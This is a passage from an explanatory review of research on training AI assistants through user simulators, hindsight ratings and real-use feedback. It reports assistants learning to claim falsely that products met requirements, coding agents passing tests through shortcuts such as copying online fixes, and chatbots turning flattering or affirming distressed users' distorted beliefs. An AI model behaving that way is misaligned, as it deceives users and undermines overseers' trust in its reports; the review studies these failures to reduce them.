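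In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one that also puts everything in lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks how the function should work. A judge that rated only the immediate reply preferred the untrained model's code because it looked more complete, but the question scored higher when replies were rated on simulated continuations of the conversation.

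Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the original Llama-3.1-8B and with the same model prompted to ask questions. The table shows results for one version of their method, which uses DPO on conversations generated during training.

| Simulated task | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share passing the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
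| Mathematics: share correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: rated interactivity (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is an average of relative improvements over the prompted model. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points, and the largest means eight more mathematics problems solved out of 200. Interactivity ratings improved much more, but the training reward included a similar rating.

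On a separate set of questions about short texts, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also learned to ask when it didn't need to, and gave a direct answer to only 72% of the clear questions, down from 90%.

### What 201 people thought of it

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Each person exchanged at least eight rounds of messages with the assistant and rated the document from 1 to 10. CollabLLM's documents averaged 8.5. About 57% of its users gave their document at least 9, compared with 39% of the original model's users, but the shares who gave at least 8 were close, at 91% and 89%. About 64% of CollabLLM's users found it highly engaging, compared with 43% for the original model.

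The paper reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction, which appears to be the difference between the 56.9% and 39.3% of users who rated their documents at least 9. If so, the share of top ratings rose by 17.6 percentage points, and average satisfaction may have risen by much less. With about 60 people per assistant, the standard error of this difference is about nine points, so the result is encouraging but uncertain.

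Completion times help answer the objection that questions tire people. CollabLLM's users finished 10.4% faster than those with the original model, which saved about three minutes in a conversation of average length. They finished 15.6% faster than those whose assistant had only been prompted to ask questions. One person complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over", though one CollabLLM user also had to repeat information. The complaint about the original model was instead that it agreed with nearly everything. This evidence suggests that good questions can save people time, but telling a model to ask more questions may not.

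### Three later ways to reward collaboration

Simulating several futures for every reply is expensive. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, instead train a critic, a model that scores each message using information that the agent doesn't have. In their programming task, a simulated colleague wants a Python function and answers questions from a reference solution. The critic sees that solution too. It scores a message $a_t$ of $L$ tokens by

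$$A(o_t,a_t,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)},$$

where $o_t$ is the conversation so far and $c$ is the reference solution. The critic learns from pairs of whole conversations, with the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the sums of their message scores. At each turn the agent then writes 16 possible messages, and DPO trains it to prefer one from the critic's top half to one from the bottom half.

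Talking to the colleague helped even before training. Llama-3.1-8B solved 6.9% of the tasks when it had to write the function immediately and 22.4% when it could ask questions first. Trajectory-level DPO raised this to 34.4% and SWEET-RL to 40.4%, level with GPT-4o. But when SWEET-RL's critic couldn't see the reference solution, the success rate was only 31.2%, lower than with trajectory-level DPO. A holiday plan has no reference solution, though a developer could show the critic a simulated family's hidden preferences instead. The result would then depend on how realistic the simulated family was.

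Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, are more concerned with variety. They built eight environments with simulated users, including guessing games, customer service and the travel tasks from their earlier benchmark, UserBench. The model trains on five and faces the other three only in testing. It earns points $r_j$ for progress at turn $j$, and early progress counts for more:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-1} r_j.$$

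With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point in the first turn counts as 1 and a point in the tenth as about 0.39, which discourages the agent from dragging out the conversation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.57 across the eight environments, compared with 0.51 when points from every turn counted equally. On the travel tasks it scored 0.57 and GPT-4o scored 0.36, although GPT-4o hadn't been trained on tasks of this kind.

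In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train agents with rewards and penalties that depend on how hard their questions are to answer. Their method, PPP, adds together rewards for completing the task (productivity), asking questions that take little effort to answer (proactivity), and following the user's preferences about the interaction (personalisation). The agent gets a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are easy. It loses 0.1 for a question the user can't answer and 0.5 for one that would require extra work from the user, such as inspecting code. The interaction preferences include answering one question at a time, answering only at the start, and choosing from a list of options.

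In preliminary runs without penalties or bonuses, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and about half of them were good. With both, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good. The main results below are for agents that had to find the relevant functions in a software project after a vague request. All scores are out of 100.

| Training reward | Finding the right functions | Little effort for the user | Following interaction preferences |
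|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training the agent only on task success made it worse at following users' preferences about the interaction. Adding the other two rewards fixed this with almost no loss of task performance. This is some of the clearest evidence that training for better results doesn't automatically make an agent considerate, so developers have to reward considerate conduct separately.

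Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on 100 software tasks. Participants gave the PPP agent an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The PPP agent fixed only 71% of the problems, while GPT-5 fixed 85%, so the way it interacted with people may have made up for some of its failures. Participants said it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions. But it asked more questions that took a lot of effort to answer than the other two agents did, although such questions had been rare in simulation. Some participants complained of generic questions, or said the agent got stuck in a loop when they couldn't supply a detail.

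### Simulated users answer too readily

The simulated users in these experiments know what they want and usually say so when asked. Wu and colleagues instruct theirs to be vague at first and make the occasional mistake, but to provide the necessary information if the assistant asks for details. Almost any relevant question is useful with such a user. Saracay and colleagues point out that if the user can answer everything, the agent's best strategy is to bombard them with questions.

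*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 user simulators on a customer-service benchmark. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little frustration and gave more favourable feedback than people did, and agents succeeded more often with them. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Their simulators were least accurate at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

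Simulated users don't always bias results in the same direction. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulations overestimated agents on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated them on hard ones. When Qian and colleagues replaced the simulated user with people in two guessing games, their models did better. In one game, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 because people volunteered hints, whereas GPT-4o, the simulated user, had mostly replied "yes", "no" or "maybe". But people enjoy helping in a game, and they may volunteer less when they are tired and trying to book flights.

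Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a user simulator's realism matters for training, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained the same small assistant against each of two simulators based on the same model. One was prompted to play a user, and the other was trained to imitate users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. In the evaluation, 283 people saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one at each turn. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the prompted simulator.

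This seems to conflict with the CollabLLM study, which also used a role-playing simulator and found benefits for real writers. The two experiments used different models and rewards, and Suh and colleagues' participants chose a reply at every turn, so questions whose benefit comes later were at a disadvantage. But that disadvantage applied to both trained assistants, so the difference between them is still good evidence for realistic simulators.

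Enlarging the imitator produced a significantly better assistant on a benchmark of real requests, but enlarging the role-player did not. The imitator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and close to zero in mathematics and coding, which suggests that realism matters most in open-ended tasks. Enough human data for travel planning is hard to find. In WildChat, 91% of conversations have at most five user messages, so it contains few examples of someone working through a long plan.

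### Showing a plan instead of asking

An assistant can also learn by showing the family a plan and seeing how they react. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* They start from the premise that people's requests often rule out plans they would happily accept. A traveller may ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but accept 3.3 if meals cost less than 30 dollars. A planner that treats 3.8 as a hard constraint will never consider those cheaper restaurants.

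Before planning begins, the agent can revise the conditions in the request. It has ten units of feedback, and each answered question or judged plan uses one. A simulated traveller accepts any plan that meets one non-negotiable condition and is at least about as good as the best plan the original request allows. Zhang and colleagues ran several fixed strategies with Gemini 3.6 Flash on 88 travel tasks. The first two columns of numbers give more weight to plans the traveller feels strongly about.

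| Strategy | Acceptable plans that the revised conditions allow | Allowed plans that are acceptable | Final plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original request | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12% |
| Ask about preferences | 9.6% | 14.7% | 22% |
| Show one plan outside the request at a time | 43.6% | 14.2% | 35% |
| Show pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 28.6% | 14.6% | 26% |
| Use the correct trade-off from the start | 53.8% | 26.5% | 55% |

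Showing plans worked better than asking questions. The first plan shown roughly doubled the acceptance rate, which stopped rising after about four units of feedback. Agents that were free to choose their own approach showed plans in only about a tenth of their actions.

However, the experiment's design favours showing examples. Judging a whole trip counts the same as answering one question, although a family needs much longer to read an itinerary. The simulated traveller also judges every plan exactly but answers questions without giving numbers, so the design partly assumes that people judge plans more precisely than they describe their preferences. When the same Gemini model could freely mix questions, checks and examples, travellers accepted 31% to 36% of its plans, about the same as with the best fixed strategy. The results support adding examples to the conversation but give no reason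 to stop asking questions.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes a way to train models to draw out preferences as they work. It uses a simulated user whose broad wishes become more specific as the model presents relevant options, and the model earns a reward when they do. The model learns to offer a range of options while the user is unsure and to refine one once the user's wishes are clear. In a study with 75 people, conversations with the trained models were more satisfying and efficient than those with the comparison models.

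### Whether examples change the preference

The order in which the assistant shows hotels can also distort what it learns. Suppose 100 adults have no settled view, and each has a 70% chance of choosing whichever hotel they see first. An assistant that always shows the guesthouse first will record about 70 preferences for guesthouses, although it has measured only the effect of the order. Training on those choices would teach it to recommend guesthouses to everyone.

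Most of the training methods above can't detect this problem, because their simulated users, like COPREF's, have fixed goals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their experiment. With real users, an assistant trained to maximise satisfaction could succeed by steering people towards whatever is easiest to book. One environment in *UserRL* rewards the model for changing a simulated user's mind in an argument. The same model also trains on travel planning, but Qian and colleagues didn't test whether the persuasive habits carry over to it.

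Avoiding examples wouldn't make the assistant neutral, since Slovic's work shows that the form of a question also affects the answer. It would be more practical for the assistant to show contrasting options together and vary their order. If the 100 adults saw the guesthouse first only half the time, their choices would split about evenly, and the assistant could tell that they had no strong preference.

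Some evidence also suggests that people don't simply accept what an assistant shows them. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people to choose between a plan that fitted a traveller's request and one that broke it. Most participants chose the second plan in every scenario where it compensated with something the traveller valued, but when it offered something the traveller didn't care about, most chose the plan that fitted the request. However, the participants were choosing for a traveller whose tastes had been described to them, which left less room to steer them than if they had been choosing their own holiday.

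## The view that results and real use should be the signal

Some researchers argue that developers should train models on what happens when people carry out a plan. When a family compares itineraries, corrects a rubric or answers an assistant's questions before a trip, nobody has yet climbed the hill to the hotel or sat through the late flight, so a high rating for an itinerary is a prediction that the trip will go well.

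People seem to predict how the work will turn out even when they judge only a small part of it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that evaluators judge an unfinished trajectory by imagining how it will continue. They may prefer one of two equally good beginnings because they expect it to end better. This is sensible, but the assistant writes much of what they base the prediction on.

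Suppose a hotel's listing doesn't mention a lift, and half of such hotels have one. A stay is worth 10 to the family with a lift and −10 without, so the booking is worth zero on average. If an assistant tells the family that the listing doesn't mention a lift, they will expect a value of about zero. If it writes "fully accessible" instead, their confidence in a lift might rise to 95%, and the value they expect to $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 10 = 9$. Training on ratings that reflect this expected value would reward the unsupported claim, although the hotel is the same.

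### Showing the evaluator a consequence first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give this argument a formal version. Let $s$ stand for the facts that decide how the trip goes, and $U(s)$ for the benefit to the family. In simplified form, the two values an evaluator could report are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s)\big],$$

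where $b$ is what the person believes after talking to the assistant and $P$ is a simulator's prediction. The assistant can raise the first value by changing $b$. It can't change $P$, provided the simulator never reads what the assistant wrote. The simulator may be wrong about the lift, but the assistant has nothing to gain from making it wrong.

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) adds a step before the rating. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, and a language model simulates the consequence. The evaluator sees that consequence and then chooses the better of two conversations. The assistant trains on these choices in the usual way, with DPO or reinforcement learning.

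The researchers tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The user had three options, each with a price and eight features that only the assistant could see. The user also had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The measured benefit was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed the requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so someone who spent $1,800 on a television when a suitable one was available for $1,440 scored 0.8.

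In the shopping simulations, a language model played both the user and the evaluator. A Llama-2-7B assistant trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for benefit. It had learned to claim that products met the requirement when they didn't. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised benefit to 0.18.

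Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two assistants based on Llama-3-8B. Each person received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
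|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Measured benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Planorama, an experiment in which people used written plans to answer questions, also found that the plans people preferred weren't reliably the ones that helped them.

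The study was well suited to exposing false claims because participants couldn't check the features themselves, whereas a real shopper can usually read the listing. The session took about five minutes, nobody used a television day to day, and the "consequence" was a single fact about the item. The study is strong evidence that immediate ratings reward claims people can't check, but weaker evidence about a holiday, where much of the benefit doesn't depend on any one fact.

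Evaluators judging in hindsight also can't account for what they never see. In one failure, a user wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight recommended a suitable one for $950 and didn't mention another suitable one for $770. The simulated outcome covered only the chosen machine, so the user had no reason to complain. A family could likewise enjoy its hotel without learning that a better one next door cost less.

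The paper includes a theorem about how far ahead the evaluator needs to look. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of the future, later events can change the comparison by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ is the range of reward at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a range of 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. This covers only the part of the future that the evaluator doesn't see. It doesn't limit the damage from a simulator that gets the first fifty steps wrong.

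A crude simulator was good enough for shopping. The average benefit was still 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter assistant's own model simulated the outcomes. Predicting a family's third day in a strange city is much harder, and the way developers train the simulator could make its predictions worse. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines models that list possible outcomes with probabilities. Training on comparisons between outcomes moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes outside the reference set, while training on observed outcomes moved at most 1.4 points. A developer who trained an accurate simulator on people's judgments of which of two imagined holidays seemed more realistic might therefore make it less accurate.

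### Asking again after two days

A developer could also wait and ask the person again. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, to do this. When someone discusses a topic such as travel with a chatbot, BITE asks for a rating. When a related email later arrives, such as a booking confirmation, it asks whether they would still give the same rating. They can also choose to share their browsing history from the period in between.

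Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust changed in 40 cases, falling in 32. In interviews, one participant said they had used a chatbot's itinerary to find sights and hotels but had changed the schedule and checked prices elsewhere. Another had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that turned out to have been repealed.

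Trust was the only one of the five qualities in the main comparison to show a statistically significant change. It fell, with a p-value of 0.045, but the drop would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities. Nobody re-rated conversations at random times, so some ratings may have fallen simply because they started high. Homework made up 69% of the conversations and travel only about 6%, and a confirmation email arrives long before the trip takes place. The study shows that people will give delayed ratings and sometimes change their minds, but learning how a family judged its trip would require a follow-up months later.

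### Learning from coding agents in use

Coding agents have many more users, and their work leaves records. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used data from OpenHands, a coding-agent platform, to train a model, called a critic, that predicts whether a piece of work will succeed. They describe the available signals as sparse, delayed and noisy. Few users rate a session, those who do usually wait until the end, and a user may quietly fix the agent's code before a colleague approves it.

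The researchers divided the sessions into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent says it has finished. Their main measure of success is code survival:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment that remain in the final merged code}}{\text{lines the segment added or changed}}.$$

If the agent writes 200 lines and 150 remain, survival is 0.75. This measure assigns credit more precisely than the project's acceptance of the whole change, which would give every contributing segment the same label. But the researchers could calculate survival for only 4% of segments.

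To use the other 96%, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features that a language model can identify from the session record alone. Thirteen cover the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or taking a risky action without permission. Nine cover the user's next message, including its mood, corrections and requests to undo the work. Two cover technical failures such as a lost network connection. OpenAI's o3 labelled the features without seeing whether the code survived. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict the features for every segment, and to predict code survival where they knew it.

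To test the critic, they had it choose among eight attempts at each software repair task in SWE-bench Verified. The last column covers the 148 tasks on which only some attempts succeeded. The middle column gives the chance that the critic ranks a real segment whose code survived above one whose code didn't.

| Training data for the critic | Ranking of real segments | Tasks solved by its choice |
|---|---|---|
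| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| With code survival from real use | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| With code survival and the 24 features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The top row is the best argument for learning from real use. A critic trained only on which attempts pass tests couldn't predict which code people would keep. The 24 features then raised the benchmark result by about ten points.

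The critic's gain of 15.9 points over random choice covers only the 148 tasks where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed. On the other 352 tasks, all eight succeeded or all failed, so the choice didn't matter. Over the full 500 tasks, the gain is about 4.7 points. The eight attempts came from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When choosing among four attempts by the same model, the critic gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus, so part of its success may come from telling the two models' work apart.

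The critic can also save computing time by accepting the first attempt that scores above a threshold. This took 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight, a reduction of 83%, and the reported gain over random choice was 17.7 points. However, the critic trained only on benchmark tasks gained 12.9 points on this measure, even though it did worse than chance at picking the best of eight attempts. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 17.7 points comes from the critic's ability to recognize better attempts.

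The critic has shown less benefit as a source of training data. Fine-tuning an agent on segments the critic had selected raised its score from 46.6% to 47.8%, or six more tasks out of 500. Fine-tuning on segments whose code had survived in full raised it to 50.4%, so selecting by the actual outcome worked better than selecting by the critic's prediction of it.

### Treating the user's next message as a verdict

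*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, explains why no single reward for coding agents is enough. A good reward has to be practical at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and robust when a model optimises for it. The team argues that existing methods usually meet two of these requirements. Tests are easy to scale and fairly robust, but they cover little of the user's intent. Language-model judges are also easy to scale and more faithful, but they are easier to exploit. Expert review is too slow.

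Even test results need supervision, because some agents passed by finding the original fix online or taking other shortcuts that had little to do with solving the problem. When the team monitored agents' actions during training and penalised such shortcuts, the share of tasks that agents passed this way fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The team bases rewards on tests for software repairs, an interactive judge for web pages, users' replies for everyday coding, and an evaluating agent for whole projects.

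The section on users draws on 125,528 sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. A language model classified each engineer's reply as positive, negative or neutral about the preceding work. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied engineers usually just ask for the next thing.

Users see one result at a time, so there are no pairs for DPO to compare. The team instead adapted KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad verdicts. For a stretch of work $S$ that the user approved or rejected, let

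$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_t$ is a token of the agent's work and $x$ is the context. Leaving out two weights, the loss is $-\sigma(\beta(r(S) - z))$ for approved work and $-\sigma(-\beta(r(S) - z))$ for rejected work, where $z$ is a running average of $r$. Training therefore makes approved work more likely and rejected work less likely. The model simply imitates the neutral stretches.

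The resulting agent solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one that imitated all the sessions regardless of the verdicts. On an internal benchmark, the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%. Dropping rejected work from the imitation data lowered the average on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because rejected work still contains a lot of competent code. These are good results for such an indirect signal, but they come from benchmarks, and no users compared the two agents. Engineers also know when code is wrong, whereas a family that books the suggested hotel without comment gives very little evidence about whether it suits the grandparent.

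### What happened when approval became the reward

Users can approve of a reply for its charm as well as its quality. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested this on Meta's AI chatbot. They trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart emoji, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. They added that prediction to the chatbot's existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

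| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every message. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, although a family with unstated preferences needs the chatbot to ask more.

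A later Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), relied less on such reactions. It improved the company's AI characters over 15 versions, using trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. It used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue chatting only to help select training examples. Still, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9% in live use of one version, even though a reward model trained on user traffic had rated that version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time. The team now aims to keep that rate below 65%. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, but people can spend longer with an AI character without benefiting from it.

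*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for people's well-being, describes worse cases. In some conversations, frightened users grew more detached from reality while the assistant kept affirming their interpretation. The paper attributes this to preference labels that reward affirmation, and cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering.

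*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that explanation. It traces flattery through each training stage of three openly documented model families and finds that flattery arises mainly in pre-training and in the stage where models imitate example answers. If so, removing user feedback wouldn't remove flattery. But Han and colleagues changed only the weight on hearts and saw the chatbot's behaviour change with it, so rewarding approval can add to flattery wherever it begins. Delayed ratings help only if the person has learned something in the meantime, because someone who still believes a false compliment two days later will still rate it highly.

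### Luck, skill and delay

Results also depend on things the assistant doesn't control. Say one itinerary has an 80% chance of a good trip and another has a 60% chance. If one family tries each, there is a 32% chance that only the better itinerary succeeds and a 12% chance that only the worse one does. So when only one succeeds, it is the worse itinerary about 27% of the time. Thousands of trips would reveal the difference, and a simulator can help by running many versions of the same trip.

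Collecting more data doesn't correct for differences between users. If experienced travellers tend to choose the ambitious itinerary, it will have better results even if it is a worse plan for everyone. Similarly, a skilled programmer can make poor code survive by fixing everything around it. Random assignment, as in Meta's tests, solves this problem when comparing tones for a chatbot. Randomly assigning plans is harder to justify for a family's only holiday of the year, although a developer could randomise small choices, such as which of two similar hotels the assistant lists first.

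Developers can reduce the problem of delayed outcomes by using past ones to train a critic that scores new work immediately. The OpenHands critic does this in about a second. But it was trained on thousands of known outcomes, which engineers produced in the course of their ordinary work. Travel companies see cancellations and reviews, which are much weaker evidence of whether the third day of a trip was too much for a grandparent.

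### Whose judgment of the benefit counts

Training on benefit can also lead an assistant to override what people want. Suppose it learns from thousands of trips that families with toddlers are happiest at quiet resorts. It might then steer one such family away from the hilly old town they asked for, even though the adults know about the hills and want to go anyway. The developer has to decide what counts as a benefit, and the family may disagree.

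RLHS avoids the strongest form of this objection because it measures benefit starting from the user's own requirement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people may value the same outcome differently, and suggest personalised simulations. This leaves open when to ask people for their judgement. An adult soaked on the second day of a camping trip may regret a choice that was sensible given the forecast, but treasure the memory a year later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't try to determine which of a person's ratings is correct, and note that hindsight bias could explain some of the changes they saw.

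In the Qwen team's labelling system, for each reply, a language model records what the user expressed and, separately, whether the user's verdict was fair. If an engineer rejects work that followed their instructions exactly, the model labels the rejection "unreasonable". This label could keep an agent from learning to disobey instructions, but it also makes it easy for a developer to let the model decide which users to believe, by discarding every "unreasonable" complaint.

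The case for hindsight is strongest on matters of fact. If the hotel has no lift or a supposedly ten-minute walk takes twenty-five, the family's later rating corrects a false belief without overriding anyone's wishes. How many outings to fit into a day is a matter of preference. An assistant trained on results could tell the adults that most families with toddlers drop the third outing, and still book all three if that is what they want.

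## Whether a verdict on the whole can teach the parts

A family that rates its trip afterwards gives one verdict on perhaps sixty steps of planning. Whether a model can learn from such verdicts which steps to repeat is partly a mathematical question, and two proofs seem to give opposite answers. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that a model can learn almost as much from one total score per trajectory as from a score for every step, provided the training data are varied enough. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proved that information about an early step can fade so quickly that almost nothing about it can be learned from the final results.

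### Recovering step scores from totals

Jia and colleagues assume that every step has a hidden score and that a trajectory's total is the sum of those scores. Given the steps and the total, the learner fits step scores whose sums come as close as possible to the observed totals, then trains on them as if a person had supplied them. For example, it could estimate the value of choosing a step-free apartment by comparing the totals of plans that include one with the totals of plans that don't.

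Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total that an agent $\pi$ really earns and $\hat J(\pi)$ the average according to the fitted scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $T$ is the horizon, $n$ is the number of rated trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of scoring functions the learner considers, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant. $C$ measures how well the data cover what the agent does. If the horizon doubles and coverage stays the same, the guarantee requires eight times as many trajectories for the same accuracy. That increase is large but polynomial, meaning the requirement grows as a fixed power of the horizon, whereas exponential growth would multiply it with every added step.

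The scores for the parts of a plan could be wrong even when their total is right. The fitted scores might overrate flights by two points and underrate hotels by two. If they always do so, the errors are harmless because the total for any new plan is still right. If the errors vary from plan to plan, they can't keep cancelling, because the data contain many plans that reach the same point by different routes and then continue in different ways. The scores would give the wrong total for some of those plans.

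Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much extra data is needed to learn from totals. When a trajectory's value is the sum of its step scores, replacing those scores with one total multiplies the data requirement by the number of steps in the worst case, so a sixty-step task could need about sixty times as many trajectories. A family would never produce that much data, but a developer with automatic tests might.

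The guarantee extends to choices between two trajectories, as in standard preference training. If totals range from 0 to $V$ on the Bradley–Terry scale, the error bound of Jia and colleagues gains a factor of $Ve^{2V}$, which is about 7 when $V=1$ and about 1,200 when $V=3$. The factor grows this quickly because people almost always choose a much better plan over a much worse one, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. The same bound applies to DPO on whole trajectories, under some further assumptions.

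Jia and colleagues also found a fault in a common way of turning final results into step scores. Many developers reward a step with the success rate of the runs that continue from it, which was two thirds for washing the apple. Adding up these rewards counts the same chance of success again at every step, and the researchers constructed a case where this leads to the wrong behaviour. Subtracting the chance of success before the step fixes this. If that chance was one half, washing the apple scores one sixth. These differences add up to the agent's improvement over the one that produced the estimates, so maximising them maximises success.

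### What the data have to cover

The coverage term compares how often the agent and the data take each action in each situation:

$$C = \max_{t,s,a}\ \frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\text{data}}(s,a)},$$

where $d_t(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$ and taking action $a$. Suppose an agent makes ten two-way choices, the data contain random choices, and the state records only which choice comes next. Each option appears half the time, so for an agent that always picks the same options, $C = 2$. But its complete sequence of ten choices appears in only one trajectory in 1,024. Earlier analyses often relied on this trajectory coverage, which would require the data to contain entire plans like the agent's. With sixty choices, $C$ is still 2, while the ratio for whole trajectories is about a billion billion.

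The advantage depends on a state that leaves out most of the past. In travel planning, the value of a late flight depends on the hotel, the budget and whether a toddler is travelling, so the state has to include all three, and each addition makes an exact match in the data rarer. A language model's state is usually all the text so far, which by the last step contains the entire trajectory. The two kinds of coverage then become essentially the same, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO. Their result is therefore much less reassuring for a language agent than it first appears, unless different histories can be treated as equivalent.

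Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar guarantee for agents that gather data as they learn. It also depends on coverage, meaning that some mix of situations and actions must cover reasonably well whatever the agent might do. A simple formula for the rewards can't replace coverage. The researchers constructed two-step tasks where such a formula makes it easy to learn from step scores, but learning from totals takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features in the formula.

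### How far back a result can reach

Emadi considers a process in which only the final result is known, and asks how many results it takes to tell whether an earlier step was good. He groups the agent's possible situations into a few broad states, such as "on track" and "in trouble". A good and a bad version of step $t$ make these states more or less likely, and $\Delta^2$ measures the size of the difference straight after the step. Later steps then blur it. Sometimes they repair a mistake, and sometimes they spoil a good start. If at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference survives each step, what remains in the final result is at most

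$$\eta^{\,T-t}\,\Delta^2.$$

This produces a critical horizon, the furthest distance from the end at which $n$ results could reveal whether a step was good:

$$T_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

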